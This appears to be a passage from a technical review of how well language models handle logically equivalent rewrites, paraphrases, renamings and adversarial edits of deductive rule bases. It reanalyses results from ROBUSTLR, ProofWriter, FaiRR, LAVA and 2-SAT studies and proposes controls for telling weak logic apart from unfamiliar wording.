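The next table converts the fine-tuned models' scores in this way, assuming that the published code follows the paper's scoring method and that the models solve all the originals.

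| | Contrapositives solved | Merged conclusions solved | Merged conditions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 37% | 79% | 82% |
| T5-Large | 31% | 79% | 94% |
| T5-3B | 16% | 49% | 94% |
| T5-11B | 28% | 28% | 91% |

The assumption about the originals is nearly right. For example, a model can score 0.98 on merged conditions only if it solves at least 94% of the originals in that set. If a model misses some originals, it may have solved slightly more rewrites than the table shows.

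T5-Large fails on about two thirds of the contrapositive rewrites, although its score of 0.77 looks like only a moderate loss from near-perfect held-out accuracy. Converting scores to the share of rewrites solved also makes the difference between model sizes much clearer. On merged conclusions, the score falls from 0.93 for T5-Large to 0.76 for T5-11B, while the share solved falls from 79% to 28%. T5-11B had only two passes through the training data, so size may not be the cause, but greater size clearly didn't help here.

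### Which contrapositives the models solve

The scores for each label show where the models go wrong on the contrapositives. For every model and training set, the average of the three label scores is within 0.01 of the overall score, so the label scores appear to be on the same scale as the overall score and have the same floor of 0.67. The last row of the next table gives the scores of a forward chainer that solves every original but can't reason backwards.

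| | True | False | Unknown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| T5-Large | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| T5-3B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Forward chainer | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The forward chainer derives nothing new from the rewritten rules, so it answers Unknown every time. That is the right answer for a third of the problems, and it gives the program an overall score of 0.78. None of the fine-tuned models scores more than 0.01 higher.

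By the same conversion as before, the models solve between 7% and 25% of the rewrites whose answer is True or False. Some of these rewrites may not test the law, because no rule is needed to judge a statement that is also one of the facts.

But the models don't behave exactly like the forward chainer, because they also make mistakes when the answer is Unknown. RoBERTa-Large solves about 70% of those rewrites and T5-3B only about 28%. On the rest, they must be answering True or False when neither follows, and an inability to reason backwards doesn't explain that.

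Another experiment suggests that the models may be giving the opposite of the right answer on contrapositives. Sanyal and colleagues removed all Unknown problems from the training and test data and retrained RoBERTa-Large. It scored 0.72 on contrapositives, 0.87 on merged conclusions and 1.00 on merged conditions. With only two possible answers, a model that guessed on the rewrites would get half of them right and score 0.83. RoBERTa-Large's score of 0.72 means that it got only about 16% of the contrapositive rewrites right.

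A program that only matches words would produce this pattern. It looks for the statement in the rules and answers True if it finds the same wording, or False if the two differ by a "not". This works every time in the training data without Unknown, because each sentence keeps the same form throughout the rule base and every statement to judge is either provable or the negation of something provable. Replacing a rule with its contrapositive adds or removes a "not" in each half, so "Erin is kind" now matches "If Erin is not kind" and the program answers False. It would score 0.67 on contrapositives and 1.00 on both merges. RoBERTa-Large's 0.87 on merged conclusions doesn't fit exactly, but the scores are close enough to make this shortcut a plausible explanation.

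The experiment was meant to remove misleading patterns in the data. Sanyal and colleagues argue that the model could not have learned any statistic of the data, because every rule base had equal numbers of True and False statements. This balance prevents patterns such as statements usually being True when the rule base has many rules, but not patterns that depend on how the words of a statement match those of the rules.

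### Scores that disagree

Two of ROBUSTLR's equivalence scores differ between tables in the paper. One is RoBERTa-Large's contrapositive score after All training, which is 0.79 in two tables but 0.40 in the table that compares all the models. The average beside the 0.40 was calculated from it, so it isn't just a misprint in one cell. But 0.40 is below 0.67, the lowest possible score for a model that solved every original.

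The lower figure may be a score on the rewrites alone, because an overall score of 0.79 implies that RoBERTa-Large solves about 37% of them. But its scores on the two merges are the same in both tables, so under this explanation only one number would have been calculated differently. The 0.79 is more likely to be comparable with the other models' scores, because it agrees with the results for each label.

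T5-3B has a similar discrepancy after training on NOT. Its score on merged conditions is 0.54 in one table, but another table lists 0.96 for True and 0.95 for False. A score of 0.54 would require it to fail on many originals, which is unlikely given its other results.

The human scores are also hard to compare with the models' scores. The students scored 0.81 on a sample of 30 contrapositive problems, but Sanyal and colleagues don't say whether they paired each rewrite with its original when calculating this score. If they did, and the students solved all the originals, the students solved only 43% of the contrapositives, compared with 37% for RoBERTa-Large. If the 30 problems were all rewrites and were scored individually, the students solved about 81%, more than 40 points ahead of RoBERTa-Large. The published figures of 0.81 and 0.79 are consistent with either method.

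### Rewrites in everyday language

ROBUSTLR tested models trained on arbitrary rules written in simple templates. Liu and colleagues asked whether general-purpose models have the same weakness on more natural text. They used a generator that builds deductions one step at a time and stores each problem as both formulas and English. In one example, Aurora studies cinema, and anyone who watches classics or studies cinema can appreciate film history. The reader then applies a further rule to whatever they conclude about her.

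The dataset has one version for each of the three laws, with the rules rewritten and the facts unchanged. Another version, Mixed, uses a randomly chosen law at each reasoning step. The model has to answer true, false or uncertain.

OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B all scored lower on Mixed than on the original problems, by up to 20 percentage points. Their flip rates ranged from 21.1% to 37.5%. Rewriting the problems changed about 20 percentage points more answers than repeating the originals did, so the model with the highest flip rate would change roughly 17% of its answers even when the question stays the same. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may have lower flip rates.

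Liu and colleagues also argue that greater difficulty doesn't explain the flips. If rewriting simply made the problems harder, most flips should go from right to wrong. But between Mixed and the material implication version, o3 flipped almost equally often in each direction, as the earlier figures show.

The balanced flips between Mixed and material implication show only that these two sets of rewrites are about equally hard. They could both be harder than the originals. If both were hard for a model and it often guessed, its flips between them would also be balanced. Accuracy falls from the originals to Mixed, so the flips there are not balanced. For a model that loses 20 points and changes at most 37.5% of its answers, flips from right to wrong must be at least three times as common as flips from wrong to right.

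Repetition doesn't rule out guessing either, because Liu and colleagues repeated the original problems, and a model that answers those consistently may not do so when the wording is awkward. Asking the same rewritten question several times would show how much of the disagreement between rewrites comes from this inconsistency.

Some of the rewritten English is also ambiguous. With material implication, a rule about people who are tall or quiet becomes a sentence like "It is not the case that Anna is tall or quiet, or she is kind." This is meant to say that she is neither tall nor quiet, or else she is kind. But "it is not the case" could apply to the whole sentence, which would then mean that she is not tall, not quiet and not kind. On that reading, the rule contradicts the fact that Anna is tall. Some flips may therefore reflect a different reading of the sentence, and having people answer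 a sample of the problems would show how often this happens.

Explaining the laws in the prompt helped little. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini and Qwen a list of laws, with a short explanation and a formula for each. On Mixed, Gemini's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%. The prompt contained no worked examples, so other prompts might help more. Still, the results suggest that failure to recall the laws isn't the models' main problem. A model could state De Morgan's laws correctly and still misinterpret a long sentence with several negations.

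### Models fine-tuned on one form of rule

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models on 1,500 problems with ordinary if-then rules and tested them on 900 new problems and their rewrites. One version of each model learned from worked solutions. The other versions learned through reinforcement learning (PPO and GRPO) that rewarded only a correct final answer. The next table shows their accuracy without the additional method that Liu and colleagues propose.

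| | Original | Material implication | Double negation | De Morgan | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, worked solutions | 68.3 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | 71.0 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 70.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, worked solutions | 66.2 | 57.9 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 69.0 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
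| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 64.5 | 57.0 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 59.0 |

Every rewrite lowers accuracy by 4.5 to 12 points, but none of these models had mastered the original form. Llama with worked solutions gets almost a third of the ordinary if-then problems wrong, so its further loss of 5 to 10 points doesn't show how a capable reasoner handles an unfamiliar form. ROBUSTLR is a better test of that, because its models solved nearly all the held-out problems.

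If material implication requires more reasoning than the other laws, rewriting problems with it should lower scores the most. It does for both models that learned from worked solutions, but De Morgan's laws lower scores slightly more in three of the four versions trained by reinforcement learning. With 900 problems, each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so many of the differences between laws are too small to interpret.

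The gap in flip rates between worked solutions and reinforcement learning appears in all four sets of rewrites, not only Mixed. Llama changed 18% to 26% of its answers after training on worked solutions, 30% to 32% after PPO and 33% to 38% after GRPO, although reinforcement learning slightly improved accuracy on the originals. Liu and colleagues averaged the flip rates over three runs, but averaging doesn't remove flips caused by random sampling of the answers. The models trained by reinforcement learning may simply vary more from run to run.

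### New phrasing

The laws change a rule's logical form, but a rule can also be reworded. Crowdworkers paraphrased about 2,000 rule bases to create ParaRules. In *FaiRR*, Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022) used ParaRules to test a version of ProofWriter that writes one conclusion at a time and adds it to the rule base. The model had trained only on sentences generated from templates, and its label accuracy fell from 99.8% on those sentences to 62.1% on the paraphrased rule bases.

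Some of that loss may come from paraphrases that don't quite match their formulas, like the earlier example about people who "have a habit of being nice".

Training on paraphrases almost removes the problem. The 11-billion-parameter ProofWriter, trained on both templates and paraphrases, got 99.1% of the labels and 98.5% of the proofs right. The labels must therefore be predictable from the English, and the earlier model failed mostly because its training data lacked such phrasing. ProofWriter may have learned how crowdworkers tend to express each formula, including where their English doesn't quite match it.

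### New names

Renaming changes even less than paraphrasing, because each sentence keeps its structure and each proof keeps its steps. It can't affect a reasoner that uses only the logical structure of the rule base, whichever logic the reasoner follows. Sanyal, Singh and Ren made three renamed versions of a ProofWriter dataset with proofs up to depth 3. The first replaced every subject with a new name or noun, such as Paul, Becky, "giraffe" or "janitor". The second replaced the attributes with new ones, such as "maroon" and "thorny", and the third replaced both. The researchers made five renamed copies of each rule base, giving about 122,000 test questions per version.

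The next table shows the percentage of labels that the same ProofWriter model got right, separated by the depth of the proof.

| Proof depth | Original | New subjects | New attributes | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof (Unknown) | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 79.1 | 96.4 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 76.6 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 72.7 | 93.9 | 85.9 |
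| All | 99.8 | 89.6 | 97.8 | 94.8 |

With new subjects, overall accuracy falls by about 10 points, but accuracy on statements whose proof uses at least one rule falls by 21 to 27 points. The overall drop is smaller because it includes statements with no proof. The system answers Unknown whenever it fails to find a statement among its conclusions, so its answer for an unprovable statement is usually right even when it has written a wrong conclusion.

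The model's errors suggest how this happens. It can choose the right premises and still fail to copy a name. In one example, Chris is blue and blue people are quiet. The model cited the correct rule and fact but concluded that "Dave is quiet". Dave is a name from the original training problems and doesn't appear in this rule base. When the researchers gave the model only the rule and the fact, it correctly wrote "Chris is quiet", but it began to write "Dave" as they put the irrelevant sentences back.

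Sanyal, Singh and Ren attribute the loss to misleading associations with the subjects in the training data. That doesn't explain why the loss is only half as large when both subjects and attributes are changed as when only the subjects are. One possibility is that a familiar attribute makes the model recall a familiar sentence. The model may have seen "Dave is quiet" many times during training, but it has never seen "Dave is thorny".

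Their own system, FaiRR, is less sensitive to new subjects. One model selects a rule, another selects the facts it needs, and a third writes a conclusion from only those sentences. FaiRR gets 96.8% of the labels right with new subjects, compared with 99.2% on the originals, though at depth 3 its accuracy falls from 96.6% to 89.8%. With new attributes it scores 96.7%, slightly below ProofWriter, so its design doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar words in general.

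### Order, filler and stories

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tests several such changes on a related task, 2-SAT. The model reads a list of clauses like "Either A is false or B is true (or both)" and decides whether they can all be true together. By material implication, each clause is also an if-then rule. The example means "if A is true then B is true" and, as its contrapositive, "if B is false then A is false". The clauses cannot all be true exactly when, for some letter, assuming it is true implies that it is false and assuming it is false implies that it is true.

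The main comparisons used four openly available reasoning models from 2025, without fine-tuning: Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B. In each setting, the models answered questions about ten lists of clauses, each in six wordings. If the clauses were consistent, a model also had to give truth values that satisfied all of them.

Shuffling the clauses had a statistically significant effect on all four types of list, although their order doesn't matter logically. On one type, where many letters always match or always oppose another letter, shuffling improved the scores. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that placing related clauses together can lead a model to settle on a wrong pattern too early. Moving only the clause that linked two otherwise separate parts of a list had no significant effect. In their written reasoning, the models often restated the clauses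 as an unordered set before trying to solve them.

Irrelevant clauses, called filler, also lowered the scores on all three types of consistent list. In most of these tests, the researchers added 25 clauses about new letters to a list of 75. Filler had no clear effect on the scores for contradictory lists. The scoring may explain part of this difference. Filler doesn't change the yes-or-no answer, but a model that calls a list consistent also has to find values for the filler letters. For a contradictory list, the required answer is just "No", with or without filler.

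In another test, the researchers took 50 clauses and added a copy with different names, making 100. Someone who noticed the copy could solve the original 50 and reuse the solution. The models did significantly worse than on the 50 clauses alone and about as badly as on 100 different clauses. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition.

The choice among six fixed templates made little difference. The templates turned the same clauses into problems about subjects such as teams, party guests or open doors. One template left out "or both", which would allow an exclusive reading, but its scores were similar. But when a language model rewrote each clause as part of a detective, spy or heist story, scores fell by about 25 points.

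To check the stories, Es-sebbani and colleagues had a language model identify the two people or things in each passage and what the passage claims about each. On the first attempt, 95.4% of the clauses passed. But this check doesn't confirm that the passage still means "at least one of these is true", a weakness it shares with the automatic check on ParaRules. Some answers were also marked wrong only because they exceeded the length limit, as 30.5% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers did overall.

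### Separating logic from wording

The next table compares the losses of models that had almost perfect scores on their original problems. The figures for contrapositives and merges are the shares calculated above.

| Change | Model | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | RoBERTa-Large | about 100% | 37% |
| Merged conclusions | RoBERTa-Large | about 100% | 79% |
| Merged conditions | RoBERTa-Large | about 100% | 82% |
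| Crowdworkers' phrasing | ProofWriter | 99.8% | 62.1% |
| New subjects | ProofWriter | 99.8% | 89.6% |
| New attributes | ProofWriter | 99.8% | 97.8% |

Small differences between these results mean little, because the models and datasets differ and the paraphrased rule bases are not rewrites of the problems in the "Original" column. But ProofWriter's performance drops more with new phrasing, which requires no law of logic, than RoBERTa-Large's does with either merge. A drop after a logical rewrite is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the law, because the rewrite also produces a sentence unlike those in the training data.

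To test whether unfamiliar wording caused a failure on a rewritten problem, a suite can add a second version that keeps the original logical form but uses equally unfamiliar wording. For example, alongside the contrapositive of "If Anna is tall then she is kind", it could include "Anna's being tall is enough to make her kind". Replacing "tall" with "not short" would work only if the rule base also defined "short". If the model solves the second version but fails on the contrapositive, unfamiliar wording is a less likely cause of the failure. Renamed copies are also useful because a program can make them without changing the logic, provided that it replaces each name everywhere and never gives two people the same one.

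## Search for edits that mislead a given model

The test suites described so far apply the same kinds of edit whichever model they test, while a search looks for edits that make a particular model fail. Gaskell and colleagues built such a search, called LAVA ("Logically consistent AdVersarial Attacker"). Their main target was a RoBERTa-Large model that got 99.3% of the original RuleTaker problems right. LAVA misled it on 28.6% of the problems with one attempt per problem, and on nearly half with 16.

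A fixed list of edits tests a chosen operator, and its scores can be compared between models. A search can find faults that nobody thought to look for, but it often makes several changes at once and gives each model a different set of problems. A low success rate may mean that the model is sound or that the search is weak.

### How LAVA chooses its edits

LAVA trains a second network, the attacker, to choose among the three kinds of edit described earlier: negating the statement, deleting a fact or rule, and replacing a fact with a rule that concludes it. LAVA forms the condition of each new rule from other facts picked at random from the rule base.

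The new sentences come from templates, so they are grammatical and resemble the training data. The attacker can delete at most three sentences and replace at most three facts. Even with these limits, a rule base with seven facts and six rules allows about 27,000 combinations, before counting the possible conditions of the new rules. Trying every combination on 20,192 test problems would be impractical.

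Each training step works as follows:

1. The attacker reads the statement and the rule base and gives each possible edit a probability. For a rule base of N sentences it outputs 2N + 1 probabilities: N for deletions, N for replacements and one for negating the statement.
2. LAVA draws a set of edits according to these probabilities and applies them.
3. ProbLog recomputes the correct label.
4. The target reads the edited English and gives a probability for each label.
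5. LAVA adjusts the attacker according to how much probability the target gave to the wrong label.

Let A(e) be the probability that the attacker chooses the set of edits e, and T(e) the probability that the target gives the wrong label to the resulting problem. Training tries to maximise

Σₑ A(e) × log T(e),

which is the average of log T(e) over the attacker's choices. This sum has too many terms to calculate, so LAVA uses REINFORCE, a standard method for learning by trial and error. After drawing e, it moves the attacker's weights in the direction

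(log T(e) − b) × ∇ log A(e).

Here ∇ log A(e) is the direction that makes e more likely, and b is a running average of recent values of log T(e). The update therefore makes an edit more likely if it misleads the target more than usual, and less likely otherwise. LAVA needs the target's output probabilities but not its weights.

Training maximizes the average log of T(e), which can favor different edits than the success rate, a count of the problems where T(e) is above 0.5. Suppose one way of editing always gives a T(e) of 0.45, and another gives 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. The first has a higher average log, −0.80 compared with −2.31, even though it never succeeds and the second succeeds half the time. An attacker trained directly on success might find more failures.

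### One edited problem, step by step

The earlier example about Dave involves more edits than the three that explained its label. The original rule base has seven facts: Charlie is blue and furry, Dave is big and smart, Erin is big, and Fiona is blue and round. Three of its six rules matter here: smart people are furry, furry and smart people are nice, and nice and furry people are big.

LAVA made seven edits at once. The next table applies them one at a time and gives the correct label after each.

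| Edit | Correct label |
|---|---|
| None (the statement is "Dave is not big") | False |
| Change the statement to "Dave is big" | True |
| Replace "Dave is big" with "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big" | True |
| Replace "Dave is smart" with "If Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry then Dave is smart" | True |
| Replace "Erin is big" with "If Fiona is round and Dave is big then Erin is big" | True |
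| Delete "Charlie is blue" | True |
| Delete "Fiona is round" | True |
| Delete "Charlie is furry" | False |

Just before the last edit, one proof that Dave is big remains. Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry, so Dave is smart, which makes him furry, then nice, then big. Deleting "Charlie is furry" breaks this proof at its first step, but the target model still predicted True.

The published example gives the target's answers only for the original and final versions, so it doesn't show which edits caused the mistake. Testing the versions in between would help. For example, the edit about Erin doesn't change the label, but it puts the words "Dave is big" into a rule's condition. If the target answered False once "Erin is big" was restored as a fact, the words "Dave is big" would be at least part of the cause.

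### Why the labels have to be recomputed

Gaskell and colleagues also tried two earlier attacks on language models, HotFlip and TextFooler, which replace words with synonyms until the model changes its answer. HotFlip succeeded on 81% of the problems and TextFooler on 84% when judged by the original labels, but these figures fell to 22% and 10% when ProbLog recomputed the labels.

Because there are only two labels, the target's new answer was right whenever an apparent success disappeared after relabelling. This happened with at least 73% of HotFlip's apparent successes and 88% of TextFooler's.

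These figures depend on the strict reading of synonyms discussed earlier, and a looser reading would count some of the target's new answers as mistakes. But such tools also make edits that change the meaning under any reading. *NatLogAttack* (2023) gives an example in which TextFooler changes "Betty lives in Germany" to "Betty dies in Germany". *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler case. "My car has four wheels" implies "I own a car", but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not. The tested model correctly changed its answer to Unknown, but a test that assumed the label stayed the same would have counted this as an error.

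Correct labels matter even more when an attacker learns from them. If LAVA had kept each problem's original label after editing it, training would have rewarded edits that changed the correct answer whenever the target gave the new correct answer. The attacker could then have learned to produce mislabelled problems instead of problems the target gets wrong.

### How often the search succeeds

The next table gives the results against RoBERTa-Large after relabelling. Overlap is twice the number of sentences that the original and edited versions share, divided by the total number of sentences in the two versions.

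| Method | Success rate (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.1 | 88.9 |
| HotFlip | 21.5 | 94.5 |
| LAVA's edits, chosen at random | 10.4 | 66.9 |
| LAVA's edits, favouring sentences that share words with the statement | 12.1 | 65.3 |
| LAVA | 28.6 | 67.6 |
| LAVA without negation | 25.1 | 68.4 |
| LAVA without replacement | 10.9 | 80.3 |
| LAVA without deletion | 10.0 | 74.3 |

Without either deletion or replacement, LAVA does about as well as random edits, but with both it succeeds almost three times as often. This may be because, as in the Dave example, turning a fact into a rule makes the right answer depend on other facts, which the attacker can then delete.

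HotFlip's success rate is fairly close to LAVA's, and it changes much less of the text. However, HotFlip tries many substitutions on each problem, while LAVA's 28.6% comes from a single draw. When LAVA draws 16 sets of edits and keeps the most misleading one, its success rate rises to 47% according to one sentence of the paper and 49% according to another.

Both figures are far below what 16 independent attempts would achieve if every problem were equally vulnerable. With a 28.6% success rate per attempt, they would mislead the target on 99.5% of the problems. Instead, every attempt failed on about half of them.

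The length of the proof explains part of this difference. Length is the number of sentences in a proof, so a statement that the rule base contains as a fact has length 1. LAVA's success rate is 19.3% at length 1, 30.0% at length 2 and 47.4% at length 3 or more. Gaskell and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the target is easier to mislead on harder problems. But a longer proof also gives the attacker more sentences whose deletion can change the right answer.

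LAVA never succeeds at length 0, where no fact or rule conclusion matches the statement. A fifth of the problems have length 0, and none of the three edits can create a match. The target's perfect record on these problems is weak evidence of reasoning, because a program that only looks for the statement among the facts and rule conclusions would do just as well.

### Whether other models make the same mistakes

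Gaskell and colleagues gave the problems that misled each model to other models, to check whether LAVA's edits exploit only one model's quirks. RoBERTa-base is smaller than RoBERTa-Large, and DistilRoBERTa is smaller still.

| Method | Model attacked | Model tested | Share that also misled it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | RoBERTa-Large | RoBERTa-base | 84.4 |
| LAVA | RoBERTa-Large | DistilRoBERTa | 82.1 |
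| LAVA | RoBERTa-base | DistilRoBERTa | 81.8 |
| LAVA | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-Large | 80.2 |
| TextFooler | RoBERTa-Large | RoBERTa-base | 64.6 |
| HotFlip | RoBERTa-Large | RoBERTa-base | 55.1 |

The results for DistilRoBERTa are the least informative, because it solved only 75.7% of the original problems and would probably have failed on many edited ones anyway. The last LAVA result is much stronger evidence, because random edits misled RoBERTa-Large on only 10.4% of problems, while problems that had misled RoBERTa-base also misled RoBERTa-Large 80.2% of the time.

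All three models belong to the same family and learned the task from the same dataset, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that LAVA finds global weaknesses. The models' shared mistakes could come from their design, their pretraining or the RuleTaker problems. Testing the same edits on a T5 model trained on RuleTaker would help separate the dataset's influence from that of design and pretraining.

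### Two recurrent errors

Gaskell and colleagues also read through successful attacks and describe two errors that kept appearing, though they give no counts.

One error occurs when the words of the statement appear in a rule's condition. In the Dave example, the target may have answered True because the rule about Erin contains "Dave is big", although that rule only describes what would follow if he were. LAVA's attacker chooses which facts to replace, but the conditions of the new rules are random. An attacker that could also choose the conditions might exploit this error more often.

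The other error occurs when the attacker deletes a fact at the far end of a long proof. The statement is no longer provable, but the target model's answer stays the same. This resembles the missed deletions in Clark and colleagues' test, although LAVA can also lengthen the proof before removing the fact. The paper suggests that the model works backwards from the statement through the rules that could prove it, but stops before reaching the facts.

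A model that checks only whether some rule has the statement as its conclusion would make the same mistake. Deleting facts at different distances from the statement could distinguish between the two explanations. A shallow backward search should detect a missing fact one step away but not one four steps away, while a model that only matches conclusions should miss both.

Many failures also involved rules about "someone". The target had trouble distinguishing "if someone is happy then they like John" from "if someone is happy then Anne likes John". It also made mistakes on rules that mix named people with "someone", such as "if Anne likes John and someone is happy then they like Beth", where "they" could seem to refer to Anne. The attacker cannot write such rules, so it can only use those already in the rule base.

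The paper argues that shortcuts probably play a minor role, because otherwise the target would have failed more often. That inference is weak, because the target may have faults that LAVA could not find. LAVA has only three kinds of edit and little control over the new rules, and its objective differs from the success rate.

### How much may come from unfamiliar input

The edited problems have an average sentence overlap of 67.6% with the originals. In the Dave example, the two rule bases have 13 and 10 sentences, with seven in common, an overlap of 61%. These changes are much larger than adding one condition to a rule, and the target may fail on some of the problems because they look unlike its training data.

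In early experiments, Gaskell and colleagues saw the attacker reach a high success rate by changing most of the sentences, so they limited it to three deletions and three replacements. Raising the limits increases the success rate but lowers the overlap.

The random edits are a useful control because their overlap of 66.9% is almost the same as LAVA's. They misled the target on 10.4% of the problems, compared with 28.6% for LAVA, so LAVA's rate must also depend on which sentences change, not only on how much text changes.

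But the attacker could still have learned to choose changes that produce the strangest problems. The edited rule base about Dave has one fact and nine rules, three of them about named people, whereas all six original rules were general. RuleTaker contains rules about named people, but rule bases with this mixture may be rare. A stricter control would match the random edits to LAVA's in the number of remaining facts and new rules, as well as in overlap.

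### Later searches

Later searches with formal checks seem to have moved to other tasks. *NatLogAttack* searches for edits that mislead models judging whether one sentence entails another. It uses natural logic, which works directly on sentences by tracking the effect of replacing a word with a broader or narrower one. This lets it make edits that preserve the right answer as well as edits that change it. The models were more vulnerable to edits that change the answer. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) uses A*, a search method that extends the most promising partial solutions first, to build stories that test whether a model can keep track of what people know and believe.

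Two newer test suites use formal logic but do not search for one model's weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues apply 20 kinds of logically equivalent rewrite and look for answers that change. *SATBench* (2025) turns formulas into 2,100 puzzles in English. To check the puzzles, it has a language model translate their conditions back into formulas and compares these with the originals, partly with a solver. A search that generated its own English would need a similar check, because it would not have templates like LAVA's to keep the English consistent with the formulas.

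Searches aimed at one model are now commonly used to produce training problems. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) describes methods in which one model proposes programming problems for another to solve, and code execution or a formal verifier checks them. Most of these methods look for problems the second model solves only some of the time, because it learns little from problems it always or never solves. LAVA is meant for testing, so it looks for problems the model gets wrong. Both uses need a reliable check, and *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers should study the check that selects hard problems as well as the generator that proposes them.

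*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) reports a problem that could also affect a search like LAVA. Its generator learned to produce tasks that a predictor rated as suitably hard for the target model, but many belonged to one family. When the researchers replaced this predictor with one trained to reject that family, the generator switched to easy text-manipulation tasks. The target solved 88.6% of these in all eight attempts.

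LAVA's solver prevents wrong labels but not this kind of repetition. A success rate of 28.6% could come from many different faults or from a few that the attacker found thousands of times. Counting the successes for each combination of edits would show how varied they are, as would undoing the edits one at a time to find the smallest change that still misleads the target.

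## Rule out other causes of failure

A model that fails on edited rule bases may not have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, but its score could also be low for other reasons. The next table lists the main ones, with a control for each.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The edit produces an unfamiliar kind of rule | Compare models that have and haven't trained on that kind of rule |
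| The edited problems have a different mix of labels | Score each label separately, then recalculate the total for the training mix |
| Irrelevant sentences distract the model | Remove every fact and rule outside the proof |
| The model had too little training data | Train on increasing amounts and see whether the score levels off |
| The model is too small | Test larger versions, or set the weights by hand so that the model solves the task |
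| The model memorised its training problems | Edit training problems and held-out problems in the same way and compare the losses |
| Some problems are ambiguous or have wrong labels | Have people answer a sample and recompute the labels with a solver |

Sanyal and colleagues ran several of these controls on ROBUSTLR. Their published scores are also detailed enough to check the first two explanations.

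### Label mix and unfamiliar rules

The models do worst on Unknown problems, and some of ROBUSTLR's contrast sets contain more of these than others. To show how much this matters, the next table shows accuracy calculated in two ways from the scores that Sanyal and colleagues report for each label. The first uses the test set's mix of labels, and the second uses equal numbers of each label, roughly as in the training data. Both calculations assume that the reported scores are shares of correct answers.

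| | "And", test mix | "And", equal mix | "Or", test mix | "Or", equal mix | "Not", test mix | "Not", equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| T5-Large | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| T5-3B | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

With equal numbers of each label, T5-Large's lead on "or" disappears, and its three scores are within two points of each other. The label mix therefore explains most of the differences between operators for this model. But it doesn't explain the failure itself, because T5-Large scored 0.99 on held-out problems and at most 0.67 here.

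Unfamiliar rule forms are not a good explanation either. The NOT training set has no rules with two conditions, while the All set has many. If the form of the rule were the obstacle, training on All should help a model recognise when a rule with "and" doesn't apply. T5-Large answers 13% of the Unknown problems in the "and" set correctly after either kind of training. RoBERTa-Large improves only from 24% to 28%, and T5-3B falls from 53% to 43%.

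### Distractors, training data and model size

ROBUSTLR's contrast sets come in two versions, one with the whole rule base and one with only the facts and rules in the proof of the original statement. Sanyal and colleagues found that scores were generally better, or about the same, without the other sentences. They conclude that finding the relevant sentences is itself a challenge. This difficulty may explain some of the failures, but not those in cases where removing the other sentences left the score about the same.

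Removing distractors also makes the rule base shorter than most in the training data, which could itself affect the score. Replacing the distractors with the same number of sentences about unrelated people would keep the length constant.

RoBERTa-Large's average scores on the contrast and equivalence sets rose as it trained on more of the All data, then levelled off. This makes it unlikely that 50,000 problems were too few, but it doesn't show whether a different kind of data would help. A larger sample from the same generator would still lack the cases, described earlier, in which the operators make a difference.

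Larger models did somewhat better on the contrast sets, but that doesn't show whether the smaller ones were too small for the task. Zhang and colleagues tested capacity more directly by setting the weights of a BERT model by hand. The first layer reads the rule base, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. With its 12 layers, the model solved every problem in their format up to depth 10, using only a small part of its weights. This shows that a model smaller than RoBERTa-Large is big enough for basic forward chaining, although their rules contain no "or" or "not" and the result doesn't show that training would find such weights.

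Sanyal and colleagues also tested a model without pretraining. It averaged 0.14 on the contrast sets, compared with 0.47 for pretrained RoBERTa-Large, but as noted earlier, it probably gave the same answer almost every time. The paper's table of held-out scores doesn't include this model, so it may never have learned the original task. If so, its score on the edits shows that pretraining is needed to learn the task, but it doesn't explain why a pretrained model that has learned the task still fails on the edits.

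### What the human study rules out

If many of the problems had wrong or ambiguous labels, even a perfect reasoner would score badly. Sanyal and colleagues had three students label 30 problems from each test set, which helps to rule this out. The students decided whether the rule base entailed the statement, contradicted it or left it open.

The students' kappa of about 0.79 means that any two of them gave the same answer to roughly 86% of the problems, if they used the three labels about equally often. They averaged 0.88 on the contrast sets. Even if faulty problems caused all their mistakes, those problems would lower a perfect reasoner's score by only about 12 points, and T5-11B's score fell by 39.

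The gap is too large for the small samples to explain. The students scored 26 to 30 points higher than T5-11B on each contrast set, while a score near 0.88 on 30 problems has a sampling error of about six points.

Kappa measures whether the students agreed with one another, not with the label, so sorting the problems by the students' answers is more useful. If all three give the same answer and it differs from the label, the label or the English is probably at fault. If they disagree with one another, the problem may be ambiguous or just hard.

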